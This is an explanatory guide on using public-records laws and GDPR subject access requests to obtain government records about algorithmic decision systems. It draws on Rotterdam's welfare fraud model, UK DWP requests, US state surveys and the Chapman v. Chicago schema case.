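# Using Public-Records Requests to Obtain Government Data on Algorithmic Decisions

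## Public-records laws and the data that government algorithms leave behind

Public-records laws, also called freedom-of-information laws, let the public ask a government body for the records it holds. Journalists, researchers and community groups use them to study algorithmic systems, which are software that makes or guides decisions about people, using anything from fixed rules to machine learning. Agencies use such systems to select benefit claims for fraud checks, direct police patrols, rank homeless people for housing and advise judges on pretrial release. Agencies' use of these systems leaves records such as scores, case files, contracts and test results. Requesting those records is one of the few ways outsiders can learn how a system treats whole groups of people.

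The Dutch city of Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill welfare recipient, for fraud in 2015 and again in 2021, and found no wrongdoing either time. In 2021, investigators asked why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and they took more than five months to close the case. A machine-learning algorithm had picked her out, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a story by the magazine WIRED and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Ceelie could not tell from her own case whether the algorithm picked women more often than men, or how many of the roughly one thousand people it sent to investigators each year had also done nothing wrong.

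Answering those questions requires figures on everyone the system scored. Amnesty International's *Template Request for Information on the [X] Algorithm(s) Decision Making System* (2025), a model letter for requesters, lists the counts to ask for, each broken down by gender, income, nationality and ethnicity: how many people receive the service, how many the system classed as high risk, how many it did not, and how many high-risk cases were investigated, and with what result. Suppose a city pays benefits to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and its system flags 120 of the women and 60 of the men. The rates are 12% and 6%, a gap that no woman could detect from her own case. If investigators look into every flagged case and find nothing wrong with 90 of the women and 30 of the men, then 75% of the flags on women were mistaken, compared with 50% of those on men.

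The problem also arises with simpler software. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched child benefit claims against Home Office travel data to find parents who had moved abroad. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported that Sharna Vincent received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal that her family had booked but never taken because of illness. The National Audit Office revealed the scale of the errors in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, which found that HMRC had suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. An internal HMRC report from mid-November 2025 still predicted that around 64% of cases would prove ineligible. Freedom of information requests made that report public, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation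 after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, use "algorithm" for explicitly programmed rules as well as machine learning, because even simple formulas can play a large part in policy. The choice of word matters when asking an agency for figures. In October 2026 a British MP, Ben Spencer, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what share investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply could still be true if a model scores claims and an official makes the referral.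 Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh said at an event held by mySociety, which runs the UK request website WhatDoTheyKnow, that released records describe five models the department has built to score claimants for risk.

### Documentation, code and data

An audit is an outside test of how an algorithmic system treats people, done to hold its operator accountable. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* lists documentation, code and data as the things to request for an audit. Rotterdam eventually released some of each for its fraud-scoring system, so the examples here come from that system.

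Documentation covers whatever the agency or its vendor wrote about the system. It includes manuals for caseworkers, performance tests and data protection impact assessments, the privacy-risk studies that European and UK law requires before an organisation processes personal data in a risky way. For Rotterdam, the most informative document was the list of the system's 315 variables, which ranged from age and gender to social workers' opinions of a person's appearance and how outgoing they were. A list like that can raise concerns about a system before anyone has tested it.

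Code is the set of instructions that the computer runs. For machine-learning systems, requesters can also ask for the model file, which contains the patterns the software extracted from past cases and calculates the scores. Rotterdam disclosed its source code early on, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model file was missing. Without it, the reporters could not tell how the system scored different groups.

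Most of the data are administrative records, which an agency keeps to do its work. Some were used to train the model, as in Rotterdam, where the model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Others show what happened once the system was running, such as each person's score, whether an investigation followed and what it found. With these outcome records, an auditor can compare results across groups without seeing the code. Amnesty International recommends requesting them when a vendor's trade-secret claim blocks access to the system's workings.

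The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), a guide by the Lighthouse team, rates caseworker handbooks and impact assessments as easy to get, variable lists and performance evaluations as medium, source code and model files as hard, and training data as very hard. The ratings are based on one team's experience with more than a hundred requests about welfare in eight European countries, so they are a rough guide to what a police force or an American state agency would release.

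### How a public-records law works

In most places anyone may use a public-records law, without giving a reason or having a stake in the matter. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, sees this as the law's main advantage for studying algorithms. A lawsuit over an automated decision normally needs a plaintiff whom the decision harmed, and such people are often poor and short of legal help. Many do not know that a system scored them. Levy and colleagues note that vulnerable people are the most exposed to local government algorithms, often without notice or a way to opt out. A reporter or a tenants' association can request records on how a system treats everyone, without needing an affected person to come forward.

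A request can be short. In Illinois, an email with "FOIA" in the subject line is enough, according to *I Went To SQL Injection Court*, an expert witness's account of a records lawsuit against Chicago. Records include emails, spreadsheets, contracts and the contents of databases, as long as the agency has them. The agency then has a fixed time to reply. It may release everything, or it may withhold material under an exemption, a legal ground for keeping back all or part of a record. Common exemptions protect personal privacy, trade secrets and law enforcement. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency usually releases it with the protected passages blacked out. A requester who disagrees can appeal, in many systems first to the agency or an independent body, and eventually to a court or tribunal.

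| Law | Who may ask, and for what | Time to reply | Where a refusal can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal FOIA | Anyone; records that a federal agency created or obtained and controls | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | The head of the agency, then a federal court |
| Illinois FOIA | Anyone; records of state and local public bodies | 5 working days, plus 5 | The attorney general's Public Access Counselor, or a state court |
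| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Anyone; recorded information that a public authority holds | 20 working days, longer if the authority must weigh the public interest | The authority's own review, then the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |
| Spain's Law 19/2013 on transparency | Anyone; documents and other content that a public body holds | One month, plus one more for large or complex requests | The Council of Transparency and Good Governance, or a court |

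An agency must reply within the time limit, but its reply may be a refusal. Under the Spanish law, a failure to reply in time also counts as a refusal. Under the US federal law, if an agency misses its deadline, the requester can go to court without first filing an internal appeal.

### Records, not explanations

Public-records laws give access to records that already exist. In general, they do not require an agency to create new records or explain what existing ones mean. Someone in Ceelie's position wants to know why the system chose her. American courts have protected that interest through the constitutional right to due process, and Bloch-Wehba distinguishes it from the public's interest in seeing how government works. Public-records law serves the public's interest, chiefly through the disclosure of records.

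With a machine-learning system, there may be no record that explains a person's score. Ceelie came closer to understanding hers only after reporters had obtained Rotterdam's model and built a tool that let her enter her own details. The tool started with an imaginary average person, whose score was 0.3483 on a scale where 1 means the highest risk. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised the score, and entering that she had lived in the same home for 20 years lowered it. Changing the gender from male to female raised it from a little above 0.4 to 0.5123. After her divorce and her adult son were included, the final score was 0.643, which the system treated as high risk. This explanation came from running the model, which a public-records law does not require an agency to do for a requester.

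How specific a request must be depends on the country. Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports said at the mySociety event that requesters in the UK can ask an open question, such as what a piece of software is called, while Dutch law requires them to request a specific document. Lighthouse lost time early on by sending the same template to several countries.

A law that covers only existing records also fails when the agency never received the information. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said at the same event that dozens of English councils had used software from Xantura to decide how much proof each benefit applicant had to supply. Xantura withheld the full list of predictive characteristics from the councils, calling it commercially sensitive, so the councils could not release it in response to any request.

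Some legal scholars conclude from problems like these that disclosure is the wrong tool. They argue that trade-secret law blocks it and that code would mean little to the people it affects anyway, so accountability needs new mechanisms such as mandatory impact statements. Bloch-Wehba replies that most of the secrecy around government algorithms arises because agencies buy systems from private companies under contracts that promise confidentiality, and that access law can challenge those contracts. Bloch-Wehba's article expressly leaves machine learning for later work. The Rotterdam case supports part of each position. The source code alone did not answer the main question, but with the model file and months of work, specialists produced an account that Ceelie could use.

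### Requests for one's own data

People in the European Union and the UK have a separate right to see their own data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, which the UK kept in its own version. An organisation that receives a subject access request must confirm whether it processes the person's data, supply a copy, and explain why it uses the data, who receives them and how long it keeps them. The right applies to companies as well as public bodies. People can request only their own data, but someone else, such as an advice centre, can send the request for them.

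A Rotterdam resident whom WIRED calls Oran used such a request after a long fight over a fraud accusation, of which a court eventually cleared him. Five months later he received his risk scores for 2018 and 2019. They placed him among the top 15% of benefit recipients, and his postcode, his history of depression and social workers' assessments had all raised the score. The files also showed that the city had selected him because it was checking single men as a group, not because of the algorithm. He could not have learned this from a table of totals, though his own file did not show how the city had scored anyone else.

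Groups combine public-records requests with subject access requests when they need both the overall pattern and individual cases. Lighthouse Reports used public-records requests to get Rotterdam's system and asked welfare recipients to request their own scores and variables under the GDPR, partly to establish whether the algorithm or some other method had selected them. Where a private company runs the system and no public-records law applies, pooled subject access requests may be the only legal way to get the data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, cites both OpenSCHUFA, a campaign to expose bias in a German credit score, and tools that help Uber drivers pool their records. Because participants volunteer, drivers with a grievance may be more likely to take part, so their records can prove that something happened without showing how common it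 is. Each participant also has to understand and agree to what the researchers will see, which for a benefit claimant can include medical history.

### The stages of a request

Before requesting public records about an algorithm, a requester searches agency reports, procurement notices and other people's published requests to find out what exists. Lighthouse Reports then asks the agency's press office which systems it uses, what kinds of data go into them and whether a vendor is involved. The first formal request is for standard documents such as impact assessments, contracts and the codebook that explains the database. Geiger recommends leaving manuals, variable lists and performance tests for a second request, and code, models and training data for a third. An agency that receives the whole list at once may refuse all of it, and the early documents help make later requests more precise.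 This order takes longer, and where each reply takes months, a requester may have to combine steps. After each reply, the requester checks what is missing, narrows the request or negotiates, and appeals refusals worth contesting. Once files arrive, someone has to work out what the columns and codes mean, test the figures, give the agency a chance to respond, and then share the results with the people the records are about.

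## What agencies sent back when researchers asked about their algorithms

In the autumn of 2015, journalism students at the University of Maryland asked all 50 US states for records on the algorithms in their criminal-justice systems. *We need to know the algorithms the government uses* (Diakopoulos, 2016) describes the project, which Nicholas Diakopoulos ran with a colleague's media law class. The aim was to find out whether public-records laws written before computers were widespread could get them information about software. The students requested documents, mathematical descriptions, data, contracts, source code and validation studies (which test how well a score predicts what later happens) for any algorithm a state used in decisions on bail, sentencing, probation or parole.

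Diakopoulos names four states that sent information about how their algorithms worked. Oregon gave the 16 variables in its model for predicting reoffending and the weight of each. North Dakota sent a spreadsheet with the equation for the date when a prisoner could first be considered for parole. Idaho and New Mexico sent partial descriptions of their risk assessments. None of the documents explained how the risk assessments were developed or tested, so even with Oregon's variables and weights, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model's scores predicted reoffending.

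Nine states refused, saying the information belonged to a company. Hawaii and Maine cited the copyright on the LSI-R, a commercial questionnaire for estimating the risk of reoffending. Louisiana said its contract with a developer barred release for six months, and Colorado replied that software was not a "document" under its law. The article accounts for fewer than twenty of the fifty states, so it gives no count of those that never replied.

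Two law professors, Brauneis and Goodman, then asked about particular products. Their 2018 paper, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, reports on 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive tools. In almost every case, the replies fell short of what they considered meaningful transparency. One of the tools was the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. San Francisco's court had received it free from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, under an agreement not to disclose "any information about the Tool", according to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*. Kentucky had cited a contract with the same foundation when it turned down the Maryland students.

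Brauneis and Goodman saw a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy in the fact that many agencies, like the English councils that used Xantura's software, had little to disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) summarizes their finding that governments consistently lacked basic information about the systems they used, such as the training data and input variables. Some US agencies now try to get this information when they buy a system. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, has written a factsheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors to answer. People can request a completed factsheet from an agency's files, although *Disclosure or Marketing?* notes that agencies struggle to interpret the answers.

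Katherine Fink of Pace University compared US agencies' replies to FOIA requests for algorithms with the relevant statutes, regulations, advisory opinions and court rulings, and found that both the rules and the practice were inconsistent. As Colorado's answer about software illustrates, the same request could succeed in one state and fail in another because they define a record differently.

These three studies describe agencies as they were roughly a decade ago, and no survey of similar breadth appears to have repeated them since 2025. The more recent evidence is mostly European and comes from people who sent many requests to fewer agencies.

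### Lighthouse Reports and the Department for Work and Pensions

Lighthouse Reports sent more than a hundred requests in eight European countries and received piecemeal replies, according to the Pulitzer Center guide. Some agencies sent technical documents without code, and others sent code without documents. Public bodies in all eight countries relied on an exemption for records whose release would make it harder to control crime or administrative offences.

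In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, written for the newsroom The Markup, Todd Feathers reports that only Rotterdam handed over a model file, after about a year of negotiation. The city never agreed to release the training data, but officials sent them by mistake inside the code for a set of charts. Rotterdam's was the only complete set of materials the campaign obtained.

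Many of the hundred requests were part of the same dispute with Rotterdam. When talks with the city stalled, the reporters filed further requests there to keep up the pressure, and each brought a few more documents. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate of one in a hundred.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) studied other people's requests instead of sending their own. They searched WhatDoTheyKnow, which publishes requests and replies, for questions to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about fraud and algorithms, AI or machine learning. They found 51 requests from individuals and charities, and sorted the outcomes as follows.

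| When people sent the requests | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

"Answered in full" means only that the department cited no exemption, so a full answer could still tell the requester little. Three of the seven full answers concerned the General Matching Service, which compares benefit records to find inconsistencies. Another confirmed when the department's Advances Model went live. The remaining three provided general guidance, such as a data glossary and a guide to automated decision-making.

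Requesters learned more from several partial answers. The Advances Model scores people who apply for a loan to cover the wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age. The answers showed that the department's own staff had built the model, that it was trained on past applications, and that caseworkers also receive a random sample of low-scoring cases without knowing which they are. One partial answer included the fairness analysis of February 2024, which found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department released no other bias test of its systems in seven years of requests.

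Currie and Spring list 44 released documents, none of them datasets. Ten are unredacted and cover organisation or general policy, such as board minutes and the data glossary. They mark 17 as heavily redacted, all of them privacy or data protection impact assessments. Lighthouse rated impact assessments as easy to get, and the British requesters did get them, but often with much of the useful detail missing.

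Seven full answers out of 51 is only 14%, but requests on any subject often don't get full answers. US federal agencies fully granted just 12.1% of the FOIA requests they processed in the 2024 fiscal year, according to MuckRock (2026), a site that helps people file requests. The two figures come from different laws and counting methods, so they don't show whether records about algorithms are harder to get than others. But they suggest that secrecy about algorithms only partly explains the low rate.

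### From silence to full release

Non-responses are the hardest outcome to count, because researchers have to follow up on every request to confirm them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, asked many agencies about Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product from the company Pondera Solutions. EPIC staff told Feathers that many never responded, which is illegal, but Feathers gives no number. All 51 requests in the DWP collection received some kind of answer.

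In four of those cases the department said it did not hold the information. Two requesters had asked how it used AI to monitor social media, and it replied that it did not do so. In December 2023 another requester asked for the data protection and equality assessments of four new fraud models, and the department said the exercise had "not commenced". But it had released a redacted assessment numbered 1442 by February 2023, and it later gave another requester a document with that number for one of the four models. The reply may have been true only of the equality assessments, but anyone who relied on it would have concluded that no assessments existed.

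An agency's denial that it holds information can also be accurate because of how the request was worded. In April 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considered a complaint about a request for information on algorithms used in granting benefits. The ICO accepted that, on the balance of probabilities, the department held no such information (*Department for Work and Pensions*, 2022). The Advances Model did not go live until the following month, and the department's older tools selected claims for checks, which is arguably different from assessing whether to grant them.

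Agencies may respond to the cost of a request by charging the requester or by refusing. Neither Diakopoulos nor Currie and Spring count fee demands. In the DWP correspondence, the department first refused one request, saying a reply would exceed the legal cost limit, but released eight heavily redacted impact assessments after a complaint to the ICO. When a later requester asked about the algorithms the department uses, it refused on cost grounds, and ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026) upheld the refusal.

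Most outright refusals named an exemption. The Department for Work and Pensions cited the law-enforcement exemption in all seven refusals up to May 2022, and in five of the six from July 2023 onwards. It argues that fraudsters could use the information to get round the checks. Asked in Parliament about transparency, it said it recognised the public interest but had to avoid "revealing publicly all methods and practices", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. In the US studies, agencies more often cited a company's ownership. The difference is probably related to the systems involved, since the European requests were mostly about catching fraud, while the Maryland students asked about risk scores that states had often bought or borrowed.

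Some grounds for refusal failed when challenged. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told one requester that the material was already public, but released five impact assessments after the requester complained. In another case, it withheld details of AI tools because it planned to publish those details in the government's public register of algorithms. ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025) ruled that the department could not rely on that plan, though it accepted that a small amount of the information was already available elsewhere.

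Some agencies sent EPIC their contracts with Pondera, which required the company to deliver validation tests. When EPIC asked for the test results, the agencies stalled or said the results were proprietary or confidential. The contracts were still useful because they showed that Pondera had promised to test the system and gave EPIC a specific record to request. EPIC did not ask for Pondera's code or training data, and Feathers usually leaves code and training data out of requests too. Counting refusals therefore understates how much information is unavailable, because experienced requesters have stopped asking for some of it.

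Agencies rarely released records in full, and the full releases differed in what they gave researchers. Oregon's list of variables and weights completely answered a narrow question, and Rotterdam's files let outsiders run the system. The DWP also gave full answers, but they did neither of these things.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Much about the Michigan Integrated Data Automation System (MiDAS) stayed hidden even after its failures became well known. Michigan launched it in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Feathers reports that it had a 93% error rate and automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of eligible people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes.

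Ten years later, lawyers for the claimants still did not fully understand how MiDAS worked. "I still don't know if we've actually seen the formal algorithm," said Tony Paris of the Sugar Law Center, a nonprofit that has represented people affected by the system's mistakes. Most of what the lawyers knew came from lawsuits by people whose tax refunds the state had seized. In 2021 more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the source code, but the bill never left committee. MiDAS remained in use after some reforms.

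The error rate was enough to show that the system was failing, but it was less useful to someone trying to appeal. Bloch-Wehba, the law professor who defends the use of access laws, told Feathers that people cannot challenge a cut in benefits unless they can pinpoint the reason for it.

Lawsuits can compel disclosure where a request has failed, but judges often decline to order it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined 24 cases with disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Most of these disputes were about criminal evidence, so the figure does not transfer directly to benefits cases, but it suggests that litigation is not a dependable substitute for a records request.

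### Why the replies do not add up to a success rate

The outcome of a request depends partly on who sends it and how far they take it. Two people who asked the DWP for the data protection impact assessment of the Advances Model accepted a refusal, while two others complained to the ICO and received redacted copies. The department also refused two requests for the model's fairness analysis when the document already existed, then released it to someone who asked in August 2024. Anyone studying only one of these requests would have misjudged what the department was willing to release.

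The wording of a request also matters. The Maryland students found that officials often did not recognise the phrase "criminal justice algorithms", and Diakopoulos later thought that "risk assessment tools" might have worked better. Lighthouse's experienced reporters lost months to badly phrased requests. In the earliest DWP requests, asking for particular documents worked better than asking general questions. But in late 2020 the department refused specific requests for manuals and assessments of its newer fraud-detection service.

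One agency's reply is also an unreliable measure of its state's law. Selin and Butcher (2024) examined how 248 US state agencies handled the same request, which was unrelated to algorithms. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership influenced what it disclosed, and the strictness of the state's law explained only part of the variation. The Maryland project would have needed to ask several agencies in each state to distinguish a restrictive law from an unhelpful office.

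The samples are also selective. Currie and Spring counted only requests made through WhatDoTheyKnow, so they missed any that lawyers or reporters sent privately. Investigations that obtained something are also more likely to be published. Amnesty International warns researchers that such projects can take years with no guarantee of success, and a team that gives up after repeated refusals has little reason to write about it. The results of the known campaigns may therefore be better than a typical requester would get, especially one without the time or legal knowledge to challenge the first reply.

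## Finding out which systems and databases exist

A public-records request must describe records clearly enough for an official to find them, but the requester has usually never seen them. Someone who wants to know how a city picks benefit claims for investigation may not know the software's name, which office runs it or what its database contains. Algorithm registers, procurement papers, impact assessments and other people's requests can provide many of these details.

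### How complete the registers are

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems that an agency or government uses. One entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register covers NiZo, which helps the health inspectorate decide which new healthcare providers to look at first. The entry describes NiZo as a decision tree built from fixed rules, lists it as "in use" and mentions a data protection impact assessment. A requester can therefore ask for NiZo's impact assessment by name, instead of asking whether the inspectorate uses algorithms.

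The Dutch register held 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to a minister's letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450. The total doesn't show how many systems are missing, but the dashboard also lists which public bodies have taken part. Of 342 municipalities, 195 had published, 89 had joined without publishing anything and 58 had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 entries. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published.

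The Dutch tax authority is easier to assess because it counted its own systems first. Figures sent to the Tweede Kamer in 2025 showed that it had 84 "impactful" algorithms. Staff had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together, and had published 35 entries. They had yet to deal with the remaining algorithms, more than half of the total.

Dutch agencies have no general legal duty to register their algorithms. In the letter, the minister called such a duty premature and said the government's audit service would test the entries for quality and completeness. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), an article on the municipal news site Gemeente.nu, described the entries as incomplete and bought-in algorithms as a blind spot.

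The UK register is smaller. Its entries follow a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory across central government in 2024. It held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By then the government had met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the many public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

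The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the published records give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That is hard to check because no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, as the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February (*Government Departments*, 2026). Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gathers the published records into one dataset and counts 136 from 73 public bodies, with no more than six from any one body.

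UK register entries can also omit what an agency would refuse to release on request. The Department for Work and Pensions told the ICO that, under the register's guidance, agencies generally need not publish anything that an exemption would cover. The register is therefore more useful for finding a system's name than for finding information an agency has refused to release.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. These don't cover systems run by states, counties and cities, which include many of the systems used to make decisions about benefits, policing and pretrial release. Because the inventories only list AI, they may also omit scores that staff calculate with a fixed formula.

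### Contracts, impact assessments and earlier requests

Agencies buy many of their systems, so procurement records often exist even for systems that a register doesn't list. Governments publish tenders on sites such as the EU's Tenders Electronic Daily and SAM.gov in the United States. The specification attached to a tender or contract can show what the software has to do and which data it uses. Matt Chapman, who uses records requests to study Chicago's parking tickets, learned from a specification that the city's ticket system ran on Oracle database software. He could then include in his request the command that would produce the records he wanted.

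According to Murray, UK teams seeking funding for a tool within the register's scope must first commit to publishing a record. Documents about the tool may therefore exist before its register entry does, and a requester can ask for them.

Impact assessments often name databases as well as software. US federal agencies publish privacy impact assessments and notices describing their systems of personal records. These documents gave researchers who later sued Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the names of other agencies' databases that ICE uses. Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance requires the city to publish a master list of its surveillance technologies and an impact report on each.

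Earlier requests on WhatDoTheyKnow or MuckRock can show which terms an agency uses and what it has already released. The Public Law Project's *What we do* describes another starting point, the charity's register of tools used by UK bodies such as the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police. An earlier release can also weaken an agency's grounds for refusing a request. When Chicago turned down Chapman's request for the structure of one database, he replied that the city had already published the structures of thirteen others after a security review.

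### When officials don't call it an algorithm

Seattle's list still left a problem for anyone asking about algorithms, because city staff did not recognize which technologies used them. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, by Young, Katell and Krafft, examines how the city carried out its ordinance. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, by Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), reports that the staff responsible did not regard any of the surveillance technologies they handled as algorithmic systems. Yet several used machine learning, including facial recognition and optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text a computer can process. The staff thought of the tools in terms of the data they collected and the privacy risks.

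If someone had asked those staff for records on "all algorithms the city uses for surveillance", they could have answered in good faith that there were none. The study covers one city, and its ordinance drew attention to surveillance and privacy, so other officials may think differently. But the Maryland students had similar trouble with the phrase "criminal justice algorithms". The problem probably affects registers too, because staff have to recognise which of their tools belong in them.

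A safer request describes what the software does. It can ask about software that "scores, ranks, matches, flags or identifies" people or vehicles, and then give examples from the agency's own work. That wording also covers simple tools. Katell and colleagues point out that even Microsoft Excel can be part of an automated decision process.

### Database schemas and data dictionaries

Once requesters know which system to ask about, they next need to find out what its database contains. A database's schema lists the names of its tables and the columns in each. *I Went To SQL Injection Court* compares a database to a spreadsheet file with dozens of tabs, where the schema is the tab names and each tab's header row. Some definitions of a schema, including the one the court used in the ICE case, also cover the links between tables.

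Suppose a city runs ClaimCheck, an invented system that scores benefit claimants for fraud risk. Its schema might look like this:

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| CLAIMANT | claimant_id, birth_year, gender, postcode |
| RISK_SCORE | score_id, claimant_id, score_date, model_version, score, referred |
| INVESTIGATION | investigation_id, score_id, date_opened, date_closed, outcome_cd |

CLAIMANT has one row for each person. Someone whom the city scores every year has several rows in RISK_SCORE, all with the same claimant_id. This column is the primary key in CLAIMANT, which identifies each row, and a foreign key in RISK_SCORE, which refers to a row in another table. Similarly, the score_id column connects each investigation to the score that led to it.

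The outcome_cd column contains codes, perhaps 1, 2 and 3. Code 1 might mean that the investigator found nothing wrong, and code 2 that the claimant had made an honest mistake. To interpret the codes, a requester needs the data dictionary, a document that lists the meaning of each column and code. Some agencies keep the meanings of codes in separate "lookup tables" inside the database.

A requester who has the schema can use its column names to ask for the score and the "referred" entry in every RISK_SCORE row from 2025, along with the claimant's gender and the outcome of any investigation. A database administrator can turn that into one query. The requester could then compare how often the system flagged women and men, and how often investigators found nothing wrong. Without the schema, a requester might ask for "all data on whether the fraud algorithm is unfair to women". An official would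 have to decide what counts as unfair and which of the city's files are relevant, and could reasonably reply that no such record exists.

The schema also shows that ClaimCheck has no nationality column, so a request for scores by nationality would fail unless another city database held that information.

### Chapman v. Chicago

Agencies sometimes refuse to release a schema on security grounds. Chapman's dispute with Chicago began with CANVAS, a system IBM developed for the city in 2002 to handle parking, red-light and speed-camera tickets. He had already contributed to reporting that found heavier ticket enforcement in majority-Black neighbourhoods, and he wanted to know what else the system held. In *CANVAS Database Schema* (August 2018), he asked for "an index of the tables and columns within each table" and the type of data in each column, but not for any ticket records. He included a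 short query that would make Oracle print the list.

The city's Department of Finance refused, citing an exemption in the Illinois Freedom of Information Act for technical information about computer systems. The exemption lists items such as software, file layouts and user guides, and ends with "any other information that, if disclosed, would jeopardize the security of the system". Chapman sued in November 2018, and the case went to trial in January 2020.

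The experts argued mainly about SQL injection, a common attack on databases. SQL is the language many programs use to send commands to a database. For example, a program might insert the name a user types into a command that looks up that person's tickets. If the program doesn't handle the text safely, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will carry it out.

Bruce Coffing, Chicago's chief information security officer, testified that the schema would help such an attacker avoid detection. A column of surnames might be named "L_name" or "last_name", and an attacker who had to guess would make mistakes that could alert the city's defenders. One who knew the right name could blend in with normal activity, then change payment records or delete data.

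Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher who testified for Chapman, replied that attackers find these flaws in a program's source code, which Chapman had not requested. He said the schema is one of the first things an attacker gets from a successful SQL injection. He later wrote in *I Went To SQL Injection Court* that automated programs probe every computer on the internet all the time, so a few wrong guesses would hardly stand out.

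Ptacek conceded that he had never worked with CANVAS and that a schema could help an attacker choose which of several systems to target. He had also written that the schema would be of "marginal value" to an attacker, which the city quoted as an admission that it had some value. The judge still found Ptacek persuasive and ordered the city to release the schema, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. Both courts read the words "would jeopardize" as applying to every item in the exemption, so the city had to prove that releasing the schema would endanger the system, and it had not done so.

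In May 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions in *Chapman v. The Chicago Department of Finance* (2023). The justices held that "would jeopardize" applied only to "any other information". The law presumes harm from the items it names, including file layouts, so an agency can withhold those without proving any danger. To decide whether a schema is a file layout, the court consulted two dictionaries. One defined a file layout as a description of how data are arranged in a file, and the other defined a schema as a structured framework or plan. The justices saw "a difference in name only" between the two.

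Ptacek objects that a schema is designed so that people don't need to know how the data are arranged in files, and that different database programs can store the same schema in different ways. His description is technically sound, but the law didn't define "file layout", so the court used the term's ordinary meaning. The court never decided whether releasing the CANVAS schema would have been dangerous.

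The court added that Illinois agencies must already publish a reasonably detailed list of the types of records they hold. Such a list might include "parking tickets" without naming any database columns. Matt Topic, Chapman's lawyer, told the Better Government Association, a Chicago watchdog group, that similar information about federal databases is available on a public website.

The ruling lets Illinois agencies withhold schemas but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't exempt the data themselves. State law also requires an agency to explain, on request, how people without computer knowledge can obtain its electronic records. A requester who can't get the schema can ask for that explanation instead.

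In January 2025, state senator Donald DeWitte introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0226* (2025), a bill to change the law. It would require agencies to publish a plain-text description of the information in every field, or column, of every database, and to describe the structure of their databases well enough for people to request specific queries. The bill went to the Executive and Ethics committees, but neither recorded a vote on it. On 11 April 2025, its committee deadline, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. The Illinois General Assembly still listed that as the last action in February 2026.

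### Long v. ICE

Susan Long and David Burnham ran the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a centre at Syracuse University that collects and publishes data on federal enforcement. Between October 2010 and February 2013 they sent seven public-records requests to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection. The longest dispute was over two ICE databases: the Enforcement Integrated Database, which holds records of arrests, detentions and removals, and a smaller database that uses its data to produce reports and statistics.

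For each database, TRAC asked for records describing the tables and their fields, the meaning of every code, how the tables were linked, and the name and version of the database software. ICE released 97 redacted pages about the reporting database and nothing about the main one. It cited Exemption 7(E) of the federal FOIA, which covers law-enforcement records whose release could help people evade the law. TRAC's directors sued in 2014.

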